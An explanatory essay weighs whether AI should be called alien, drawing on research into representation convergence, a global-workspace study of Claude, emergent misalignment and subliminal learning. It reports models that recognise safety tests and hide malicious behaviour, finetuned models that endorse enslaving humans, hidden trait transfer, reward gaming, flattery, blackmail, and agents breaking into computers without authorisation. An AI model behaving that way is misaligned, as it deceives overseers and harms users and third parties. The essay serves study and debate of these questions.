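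In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different designs come to organise what they know in similar ways. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that they treat pictures and texts as projections of one underlying reality, and think that networks come closer to representing that reality, and so to one another, as they grow and improve. If minds could lie anywhere in a vast space, one might instead expect such networks to organise their knowledge very differently.

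Huh's team tested whether image networks and language models place the same things close together. Suppose a researcher gives 1,000 photographs to an image network and their captions to a language model, then lists each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If an item's two lists share two entries on average, the score is 0.2. Random lists would share about a tenth of an entry on average, for a score of 0.01. The team found that better language models matched image networks more closely. The highest score was about 0.16, and the team left open whether that was impressive or meant that most of the structure still differed.

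Later work disagrees about how strong the convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for it "already overwhelming", even between models and the human brain, but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is more sceptical. Larger networks can score as more similar for statistical reasons alone, so it shuffles the items to estimate the score expected by chance and counts only the excess. According to *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which studies the same question in networks trained on recordings of brain waves, this correction largely removes the agreement about overall geometry but leaves the agreement about nearest neighbours.

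Two networks may both place a wolf beside a dog but differ in how far they place both from a violin. Similarly, the London Underground map shows correctly which station comes next, but the distances on it are unreliable.

Even the weaker result counts against the idea that networks with different designs will have little in common. It is less clear that the common ground is the world itself, as the Platonic name implies. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to record, so two networks could agree because both learned from human choices. A useful test would compare networks trained on data that people did not select, such as raw instrument measurements. If these networks matched each other but not the ones trained on photographs and text, that would suggest human choices explained the earlier match.

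### A workspace in the middle of the network

Much of what the brain does never becomes conscious. According to global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop, a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared "workspace" that the brain's specialised processes can all read. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models contain something that works in a similar way. The paper takes no position on whether the models feel anything.

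They began by looking for whatever a model is in a position to say. A network processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for each word or part of a word. Changing h slightly at one layer changes the list at the final layer. The researchers measured how much every number at the end responds to every number in h, and averaged the results over a thousand passages, so that the quirks of any single passage would cancel out. The average is a table of numbers called J. The model already has another table, W, for turning its final list into a score for each word, so leaving aside a scaling step,

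scores for each word = W × J × h

The highest scores show what the list at that layer would tend to make the model say, now or later, even if it never does. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they use "J-space" for the part of the network's activity that it picks out.

Researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained it. When they replaced the "spider" component of the model's activity with the one for "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

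The J-space is only a small part of what goes on in the network. When the researchers split the model's representation of a concept in two, the part in the J-space typically accounted for 6–7% of its variation. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the rest did so 5% of the time.

The most human-like result is a division between habit and thought. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. People show a similar division when they can speak grammatically but can't state the rules.

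Claude also resembles people when it tries not to think of something. When the researchers told it to ignore a topic while copying out an unrelated sentence, the topic appeared in the J-space more often than when they had not mentioned it, but less often than when they told Claude to concentrate on the topic. In another test, Claude read a passage that strongly implied France without naming it, and had to name a different country. It failed about five times as often when the researchers removed France from the early part of the workspace, though it could still name France when asked.

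Arithmetic looks more familiar in this experiment than in the earlier one. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 had 21, then 42, then 49 at the top of its J-space at successively later layers, the order a person would follow. The two findings are compatible, since a model could work through a calculation in the usual order and still do each addition in an unfamiliar way.

Dehaene and colleagues call the discovery a landmark, and suggest that brains and machines may both develop a workspace when they need to think flexibly. They also list differences. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself in loops, while a language model passes each piece of text through its layers once. The J-space can hold about 25 active words at a time, though many overlap and amount to perhaps six ideas, while human working memory holds three or four items. A model has no body and keeps no lasting memory of a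 conversation in its weights. It can also access the earliest words of a conversation as easily as the latest, so its sense of time is probably unlike ours.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic was studying its own models and invited the commentators, one of whom, Dehaene, acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft of his commentary. Another is that the swaps often fail. The researchers tried swapping one concept for another in sixteen kinds of question, such as the capital, language or continent of a country. They got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked well, but swaps between numbers worked badly.

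Outside the company, Neel Nanda, who leads a similar team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the company's work shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI could be conscious, consider the work the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has yet found in language models. They remain very uncertain whether the models are conscious, and have doubts about parts of the case for a workspace.

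The lens could also help investigate the worry that a model's human-like behaviour hides something alien that is waiting for its chance. Ordinary conversations can't rule that out, but a tool that reads the network might detect it. Gurnee and colleagues found that during some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, as if the model had recognised the test. Removing those words could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. In a model they knew was disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

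These are recognisably human ideas, but the lens could hardly have found any other kind. It describes a network's activity in words from the model's own vocabulary, so it picks up only ideas that fit a single entry in that vocabulary. If a model had a motive that people have no word for, the lens would miss it or show the nearest human equivalent. More than 90% of the variation in the network's activity also lies outside the J-space. Most of this seems to be routine processing, though that impression comes from the parts researchers can interpret.

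### Insecure code and bad character

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. Then they asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to a bored user, or named leading Nazis as ideal dinner party guests. On eight questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers had selected those questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often such a model would go wrong in ordinary use.

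*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises control experiments that narrow down the cause. The effect did not arise when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had asked for in order to learn about security. In the second case, the code was the same and only the reason for writing it had changed. So learning to write bad code was not enough to make the model malicious. It seems to have mattered that the model was writing for somebody who expected good code.

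Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results very surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler. The survey was a good precaution against hindsight, since almost any result can look obvious once somebody has explained it.

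An earlier LessWrong post, from March 2023, came close to predicting the insecure-code result. It described the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart to Nintendo's Luigi. Starting from janus's picture of the network as a simulator, the post argued that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes it easier to call up that character's opposite. This suggests that a small push might produce a villain, although the post did not single out insecure code as the push.

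In June 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied the retrained models with a tool that breaks a network's activity into many components, most of which researchers can roughly interpret. They compared the components before and after the retraining. One component that had become much more active was usually strongest on text quoting morally questionable characters, so they called it a toxic persona. When they strengthened it in an ordinary model, the model began to give malicious answers, and when they weakened it in a misaligned model, the answers improved. They also found that training on a few hundred examples of good conduct, on any subject, was enough to undo most of the misalignment.

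This is close to what Marks and colleagues' persona selection model predicts when developers train a language model on harmful answers. They knew of these results when they wrote, so their model explains the effect but did not forecast it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to the erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The control experiments count against a simple version of this explanation. Training on secure code, or on insecure code requested for a class, should erode about as much of the earlier training, but neither produced a villain. A model that had only lost its safety training should also resemble a base model, which would be more likely to continue a question about dinner guests like an average web page than to praise Nazis. Both explanations could still be partly right, since a villain may be easier to bring out once the earlier training has weakened.

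The effect has also appeared in newer models. When *Nature* published the study in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

People don't usually react this way. A programmer who spent a month writing faulty code for money might feel guilty or grow careless, but one would not expect him to start recommending the enslavement of humanity. The closest human parallel is in fiction, where the model's behaviour would be quite ordinary, because a character who deceives someone early in a story often turns out to be wicked in general.

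### A trait passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025, is harder to explain in human terms. The researchers gave one model, the teacher, a trait, for example by telling it that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, removed anything that was not a number, and trained a second model, the student, on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

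In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student model trained only on numbers such as 845, 778 and 982 replied "Purrfect!" when asked for its favourite animal, so it had picked up a way of speaking as well as a preference for cats. Cloud's team reported the effect in GPT-4o, in models of the GPT-4.1 family and in Qwen2.5-7B, and another group found it in Google's small Gemma-3-4B. Malicious tendencies could pass from teacher to student in the same way as a preference for owls.

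The effect generally failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers do not carry a hidden message that any reader could in principle decode, and a short calculation shows what else might be going on. Suppose that both models start from the same weights, and that acquiring the trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Take any input, and let g be the list showing how strongly the model's output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · d, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Training the student to copy the teacher changes its weights by

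η × (g · d) × g

where η sets the size of the step. The part of this change that points in the direction d is proportional to

η × (g · d)²

Because a square can't be negative, a small enough step towards copying the teacher on any input moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, or at worst not away from it. Cloud's team proved a more general version of this. If the student starts from different weights, its g has no particular relation to d, and the guarantee no longer holds.

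The calculation shows which way the student moves but not how far, and a tiny movement might have no visible effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the visible effect comes from LoRA, a way of training a model further that takes less computing power. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each large table of them. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction made from two tables, each 4,096 by 8, has only 65,536. If the paper is right, students trained with every weight free to change should show little or no transfer.

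That would make the effect narrower than it first seemed, though still a practical concern, because many developers use LoRA. This is difficult to check for the models in which Cloud's team found the effect most reliably, because the team trained them through OpenAI's public service, and OpenAI does not say how that service trains models.

People influence one another without meaning to, and a teacher's enthusiasms can rub off on a class. But nobody would come to love owls by copying out lists of numbers written by someone who does. This is because no two brains have the same wiring, which is also the reason Hinton gave for why people can't pool what they learn. Subliminal learning depends on a model's initial weights, so it comes from the model's origin more than from anything it has read.

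### What people would show, and what the framings led people to expect

| Respect | Finding | Would a person show it? | Had a framing led people to expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | GPT-4.5 passes for human in 73% of games with a persona and 36% without one (Jones and Bergen) | People pass without instructions, though in these games less often than GPT-4.5 with its persona | Yes. Hinton said that good English hid the aliens, and Shanahan's account of role play fits the need for a persona |
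| Behaviour | Centaur predicts people's choices and can repeat 256 digits (Binz and colleagues; Bowers) | People can predict one another, but remember about seven digits | Partly. On janus's simulator picture, a network can continue anybody's record without being like that person |
| Inner workings | Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by one method and describes another | Sometimes, about choices and preferences; rarely about written arithmetic | Loosely. The shoggoth drawing separates the polite answer from whatever produces it |
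| Inner workings | Different networks agree about which things are neighbours, and less about overall geometry (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*) | Probably, since there is some evidence that brains share this structure | No. Mind design space suggested the opposite, though one of Yudkowsky's readers had predicted that minds would converge |
| Inner workings | A small part of the network's activity works like a global workspace (Gurnee and colleagues) | Yes, with a smaller capacity and with activity that sustains itself | Not by the alien framings. Neuroscientists had argued that a machine could have one |
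| Goals and character | Training on insecure code produces malice on unrelated subjects | Not a real programmer, though a villain in a story would | Hardly. The researchers in the survey were surprised, and the "Waluigi effect" came closest |
| Origin and character | A liking for owls passes from one model to another through lists of numbers | No | No. Hinton's point that identical copies can share what they learn helps to explain it afterwards |

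## Why AI is still called alien now that it talks like us

People still call AI alien even though it can now hold a conversation, and the shoggoth drawing appeared only a month after ChatGPT. Experiments have found language models human-like in some respects and strange in others, but people don't use the word only for the strange ones, such as how the models do arithmetic. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true, since people may use the same word for different reasons.

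### The difference is supposed to be inside

The simplest explanation is that people who call AI alien are talking about something that conversation doesn't reveal. Bostrom's argument in 2012 was about an AI's goals, and Hinton's is mainly about how copies of a network learn. Neither argument depends on how a machine talks, so neither man had to revise his when machines began to talk well. Their view would be more suspicious if they had first called AI alien because they expected it to speak strangely, then said the strangeness was internal once it spoke normally.

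Some people call AI alien because they think its inner workings are unlike ours, a claim that can turn out to be false. The finding that Claude has something like a global workspace weakens their case, while the way an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59 strengthens it.

It is harder to say what evidence would count against a claim about a model's goals. Some people treat a model's kindness as a mask, humanlike cruelty as something it copied from human writing, and strange cruelty as a sign of its alien nature, so any result supports their view. Their opponents can likewise explain away each oddity by tracing it to something written on the internet.

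Either side could be shown to be wrong if both stated probabilities in advance. Suppose they agree on how to sort a model's misdeeds into human-like ones, such as blackmail, and odd ones with no human precedent. The first person believes there is an alien behind the mask, would accept either kind as evidence, and gives each a probability of 50%. The second thinks the persona explains nearly everything and gives human-like misdeeds 90%. If nine of the next ten misdeeds are human-like, the evidence favours the second person by about forty to one, because the first gave too much probability to odd misdeeds. If only five are, it favours the first by about 165 to one. Agreeing on how to sort the misdeeds would be hard, since an alien could misbehave in human ways.

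### Clark's creature

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former technology journalist, has another reason for such language, which is that the people who make these systems can't fully explain or predict them. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) recalls being frightened as a child by shapes in his bedroom that proved to be a pile of clothes or a lampshade when he turned on the light. With AI, he says, people have turned on the light and found "true creatures", while others spend huge sums to persuade them that it is just a tool.

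He argues in part that AI systems grow into something more complex than their developers could have designed. He also says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed many more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier models. He compares this to a hammer that comes off the factory line and says that it is a hammer.

His best-known example dates from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by trying to get a high score. The boat kept circling in the middle of the course instead of finishing the race, hitting the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model trained on some confusing measure of helpfulness.

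The boat is an odd choice for showing that AI is a mysterious creature. Its designers didn't foresee what it would do, but anybody who knows how the game awards points can explain it in a sentence. Chatbots' flattery, another of Clark's examples, is just as easy to explain. When a friend of his has a manic episode and announces that he is off to work in Antarctica, Clark tells him to sleep on it, whereas a chatbot might tell him that he is absolutely right. In the same newsletter Clark describes a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who found that 11 models endorsed people's actions 50% more than other people did. In cases where online readers had judged somebody to be in the wrong, the models said that person was not at fault 51% of the time. People rated the flattering answers as better, and developers train models on people's ratings, so human vanity explains the flattery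 better than anything alien does.

Clark's examples show that developers often fail to foresee what a system will do, though they may be able to explain it afterwards. The insecure-code experiment is further evidence, since its results surprised other researchers. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computers.

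Before releasing a model, a company could write down what it expects the model to do in a hundred unusual situations, and later publish those predictions beside the results. If the predictions improved as models became more capable, Clark's reason for calling them creatures would weaken. Evidence that a model was only playing a part would not weaken it. He says in a preamble that he doesn't mind whether the apparent self-awareness is real or the model is imitating a person, because in either case something is going on that nobody can fully explain or predict. That makes clear what his claim rests on, but it also makes words like "creature" and "coming to life" seem stronger than the claim.

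Unpredictability can't be the whole reason for such words either. Nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next spring, but few people call it a creature. A spam filter is as opaque to its users as a chatbot is, but hardly anyone calls it alien. People usually use "alien" for somebody rather than something, and they are more likely to apply it to a machine that answers them. AlphaGo couldn't talk, but it did take the place of a human opponent. So the machines' fluency may be part of why people call them alien, rather than a reason to drop the word.

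### The reply that fear pays

David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, responded to Clark's speech within days by accusing Anthropic of frightening people to get the regulation it wanted. The reasoning behind the accusation is that a large company can afford to comply with complicated rules that would be too expensive for a small rival. Describing AI as a dangerous creature is also a kind of advertisement, since it suggests that the AI's makers have done something extraordinary.

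The speech offers evidence both for and against this accusation. Clark tells the public to force companies like his to publish data about jobs, child safety and systems that misbehave. Publishing would cost Anthropic money and might embarrass it, though it would cost a start-up proportionally more. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram (2025) describes a public divided between "doomers" and people who want to press ahead, but notes that Clark came to no firm conclusion about how imminent the danger was. One would expect a scaremonger to be more definite.

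Both descriptions of AI are worth money to somebody. Companies that sell AI as an ordinary tool would also like to avoid rules, and Clark says that they and others had spent tens of billions of dollars that year on equipment for training. So we can't judge whether a description is true by whether somebody profits from it. The accusation is a stronger objection to the choice of words than to the evidence. Researchers can count how often a model's output includes a remark that it seems to be in a test, and outsiders can check the count, but no count could show that "creature" is the right name for the model.

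### Monsters made of people

Other writers accept the comparison to a monster but deny that such monsters are new. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, the political scientist Farrell and the statistician Shalizi (2023) discuss the same drawing of a creature behind a smiling mask. They argue that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, and have called them the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy.

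*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) uses an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek to explain why language models look alien. A company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how lithium is mined, only what it costs. The price sums up what thousands of people know about mines, ships and competing uses, which is more than any one of them could hold in their head. A bureaucracy condenses people's circumstances into categories on a form, a democracy condenses their opinions into votes, and a language model does something similar with their writing. Each of these can look monstrous to a person it harms, such as a worker who loses his job because a price has changed on another continent, yet each consists of what people know and do. On this account, language models look alien because we are seeing human knowledge from outside, in a condensed form that no human mind could take in.

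This explains how a model can be both very strange and thoroughly human, without requiring any hidden purpose. It also predicts different failures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, a later essay by the same two writers that develops the idea, points out that a statistical model trained to do well on average will give up accuracy on rare cases. Suppose that 99% of the questions people ask are common, and that a model answers 98% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. Its overall score is then 97.6%, so a developer who looks at the average will hardly notice how badly it serves people with unusual problems.

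A reader of Language Log objected that comparing AI to markets and governments leaves out what people fear. Markets and governments would disappear if humanity did, whereas the AI that worries people could carry on without us. Another reader replied that the comparison is meant to deny that AI could do this. That denial needs an argument, though, and Shalizi himself mentions the relevant difference. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, he writes that markets and states run on human beings, while a language model takes in what human beings have produced. Unlike a market, a program can keep running without people taking part, as long as it has power.

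Farrell also says that none of these systems can make choices of its own. He compares the mind people see in them to the pointer on a Ouija board, which seems to spell out messages because the players push it without meaning to. He wrote this in July 2023, before companies were selling AI agents that work on a task for hours. The two men still describe the models as tools for organising what people know, both in *AI as social technology* and in the article it builds on, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which they wrote with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *AI as social technology* calls it a mistake to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making. That may be right about their motives, but an agent pursuing a goal that a customer typed in can still do things a price can't, such as break into a computer.

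Farrell and Shalizi concede in the same essay that some of the patterns a network uses internally may not correspond to any human concept. They can therefore agree with Hinton that the inner workings are strange, and disagree only about whether that is a reason to expect a revolt.

### A warning to users

People who like the word "alien" can also defend it as a warning. Users are inclined to trust a chatbot that sounds like a wise friend, and calling it alien can remind them that the resemblance may be superficial. Suleyman had a similar purpose when he first called AI a species. The defence assumes that what people hear about AI changes how they treat it.

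There is some evidence that presenting AI as a companion leads people to attribute more of a mind to it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed American adults with no special knowledge of computing one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The videos differed only in one part, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The 470 participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else. The other two videos affected people's trust in the models, but not their beliefs about the models' minds.

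Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and got the same result. These people also answered factual questions with a model's help. Those who had watched the machine video, which plainly described how the models work, were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Nobody in these experiments was told that language models were aliens, so we don't know whether that would have made people even more careful or led them to credit the models with even richer minds than companions have.

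Seeming human can make an AI system appear both more and less risky. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI systems that help people make decisions, found that people who saw a system as more human-like saw it as riskier. They also trusted its abilities more, and that trust made it seem less risky. People who knew more about the subject perceived more risk overall.

### Whom the word lets off

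The main objection to calling AI alien is that the word hides the people responsible for it. When a chatbot gives somebody bad medical advice, calling it alien draws attention away from the company that built it. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar point about calling AI a "black box", which can play down the human decisions behind a system and make the technology seem impossible to understand or change. It also notes that lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and that these comparisons have very different consequences for whether the weapons are legal.

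The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide to explaining the subject to the public, recommends distinguishing AI from human intelligence and emphasising the people who design and operate it, so that readers see they can influence it. The alien image makes that distinction well but is very bad at drawing attention to those people.

Researchers can test whether wording shifts blame, and Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They asked Americans about AI before and after giving them seven or eight pages to read. Some people read about language models and others about the systems that recommend films and products. Half the packets described AI in human terms, and half had the same content without that wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands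 how the models think and make decisions, and the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

In some questions, an AI system did some harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility. Other questions were about losing control of AI, replacing human workers, testing systems for safety and the effect of AI on society. After excluding people who had failed a reading test, the researchers had 815 responses. Human-like wording made no substantial difference to any of the answers. Another group had read articles warning of AI's catastrophic dangers, and their opinions did change, so the method could detect a shift.

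This result is evidence against the idea that human-like wording shifts blame from companies to machines, at least in one sitting. The researchers allow that years of such language might have more effect. They did not test alien wording, but a single passing "alien" seems unlikely to do much more than pages of "think" and "decide". Clark's speech is an extended argument that AI is frightening, so it is more like the articles that did change people's minds. Chen and colleagues' videos also changed what people were told, not just the vocabulary. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that critics should worry less about the word "alien" than about the argument that accompanies it.

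### Stories that were waiting

These images are much older than the machines. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular writers on robotics, including Moravec, had taken over the outline of Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world. They described a corrupt life in the body, an imminent transformation and a better existence without bodies, with computers in place of God. Geraci thought these promises also helped the field win prestige and money, so the suspicion that Clark met in 2025 was not new.

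The anthropologist Beth Singler studied posts in which people said "the algorithm" had blessed them, for example by showing their work to a large audience. Many were presumably joking. But people seem to talk about a program as they would about a god if it affects their fortunes without explanation, whatever their religious beliefs.

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about intelligent machines, published a survey of 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. One joins the hope that machines will give us power with the fear that they will rise against us. Another joins the hope of living much longer with the fear of ceasing to be human. The shoggoth, a useful servant that rebels, fits the first pair.

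According to an article from the Rockefeller Foundation, metaphors "tame" what is new by connecting it to something people already know. "Alien" does this too, because people know aliens from films. Old stories also include strangers who speak well. The demon in a folktale bargains in the magician's language, and in a passage of Lovecraft's novel quoted by Language Log, the shoggoths seem to converse with their masters by mimicking their voices. A machine that learned to talk by imitating people fits these stories better than a silent computer would.

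Fiction has no single picture of what an alien is like. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls a scene from the film *Contact* in which a woman says that if she could ask extraterrestrials only one question, it would be how they got through their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The aliens she imagines are wise survivors who could advise humans, the dangerous adolescents.

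Images of AI may also affect opinion less than one would think. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey. People who read a text presenting AI as a source of social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing machines from films had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text.

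### What the public says instead

If familiar stories were enough to explain why people call AI alien, we would expect the general public to do it too, because they have seen the same films. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked roughly a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". Twelve months of answers, collected between May 2023 and August 2024, gave them nearly 11,800 usable comparisons. Software grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged those groups by hand into twenty. This table shows some of them.

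| AI is like | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| a tool | 10% | no clear change |
| a brain | 10% | no clear change |
| a search engine | 9% | fell |
| an assistant | 8% | rose |
| a robot | 8% | rose |
| a genie or wizard | 4% | no clear change |
| a friend | 2% | rose |
| a growing life-form | 2% | no clear change |
| a god | 1% | rose |
| a figure from folklore | 1% | no clear change |

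None of the twenty groups is for aliens. The smallest group, for comparisons to a thief, contains only 57 answers, so if many people had compared AI to an alien, their answers would probably have formed a group too. Some may be among the roughly 1,160 answers that fitted no group, or in a group for unexplored places, which includes outer space. Genies, life-forms, gods and figures from folklore make up about 8% of the answers, and most people who chose them were thinking of what AI can do for them. Several named a fairy godmother. But one participant chose the golem, and expected it to turn on its creator and destroy him.

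The researchers also measured how human-like each comparison was. They counted a comparison as human-like if a language model estimated that "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" to replace "AI" in the sentence, as in "AI is a teacher." The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons also scored 41% higher for warmth and 8% lower for competence, on a measure that compares their wording with lists of words for each quality. People who gave warm comparisons tended to trust AI more, though the researchers say they can't tell whether the comparisons caused the trust.

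These metaphors may be out of date. Making Science Public (2025), a blog on the language of science, had sorted the AI metaphors of August 2024 into types such as oracles and digital assistants, most of which conveyed wonder or usefulness. A little over a year later, it found that the metaphors had changed.

Judging by the survey, though, researchers, executives and journalists call AI alien, while most other people compare it to a tool or a helper. This counts against the explanation from popular culture, which should apply to everybody. It fits the explanations from inner workings and from unpredictability better, because specialists know more about both. But specialists also read one another. Farrell and Shalizi say the shoggoth spread because of an influential community in Silicon Valley that fears AI will displace humanity, and some of its members may use the image mainly because their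 friends do. Comparing them with researchers who study the inner workings of networks but have no connection with that community would help test this. If both groups call the models alien about as often, the word probably owes something to what the researchers see inside them.

### A new entity with a human past

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has offered an alternative to calling AI alien. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave, and that it uses in training. The constitution presents Claude as unfamiliar, but not as something that came from elsewhere. It describes Claude as a new kind of entity, and encourages it not to assume that its existence is like a person's or like that of the machines in stories. But it also says that human experience has shaped Claude through the written record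 of what people have thought and felt, and that Claude needn't regard itself as an outsider.

This differs in tone from the creature in the dark that Clark described three months earlier, although he co-founded the same company. Clark wanted the public to take a danger seriously, while the constitution is also written for the model. If Marks and colleagues are right that a model's character comes from the kinds of character it has read about, a company has a practical reason not to tell its model that it is an alien, even if the description is accurate.

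The constitution is weak evidence about what Claude is like, because when Claude says that it is a new entity with a human inheritance, it may only be repeating its training. Anthropic or another developer could test how much such a document matters by training two models in the same way, giving the document to only one of them, and comparing what they do in situations it doesn't mention. If the two behaved alike, the gentler description would mostly be a matter of politeness. Any difference between them would suggest that what people call these systems is one of the causes of how they behave.

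In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak distrusts all such comparisons, especially in articles that say AI is nothing new because it is just like something else. He thinks AI based on large neural networks is fundamentally new, and that nobody understands it well enough to draw confident analogies. This objection clearly applies to Farrell and Shalizi's comparison with markets. It applies less to "alien", which implies that AI is new, but the word is still a comparison, and people who hear it will imagine the fleet, the mask or the tentacles for themselves.
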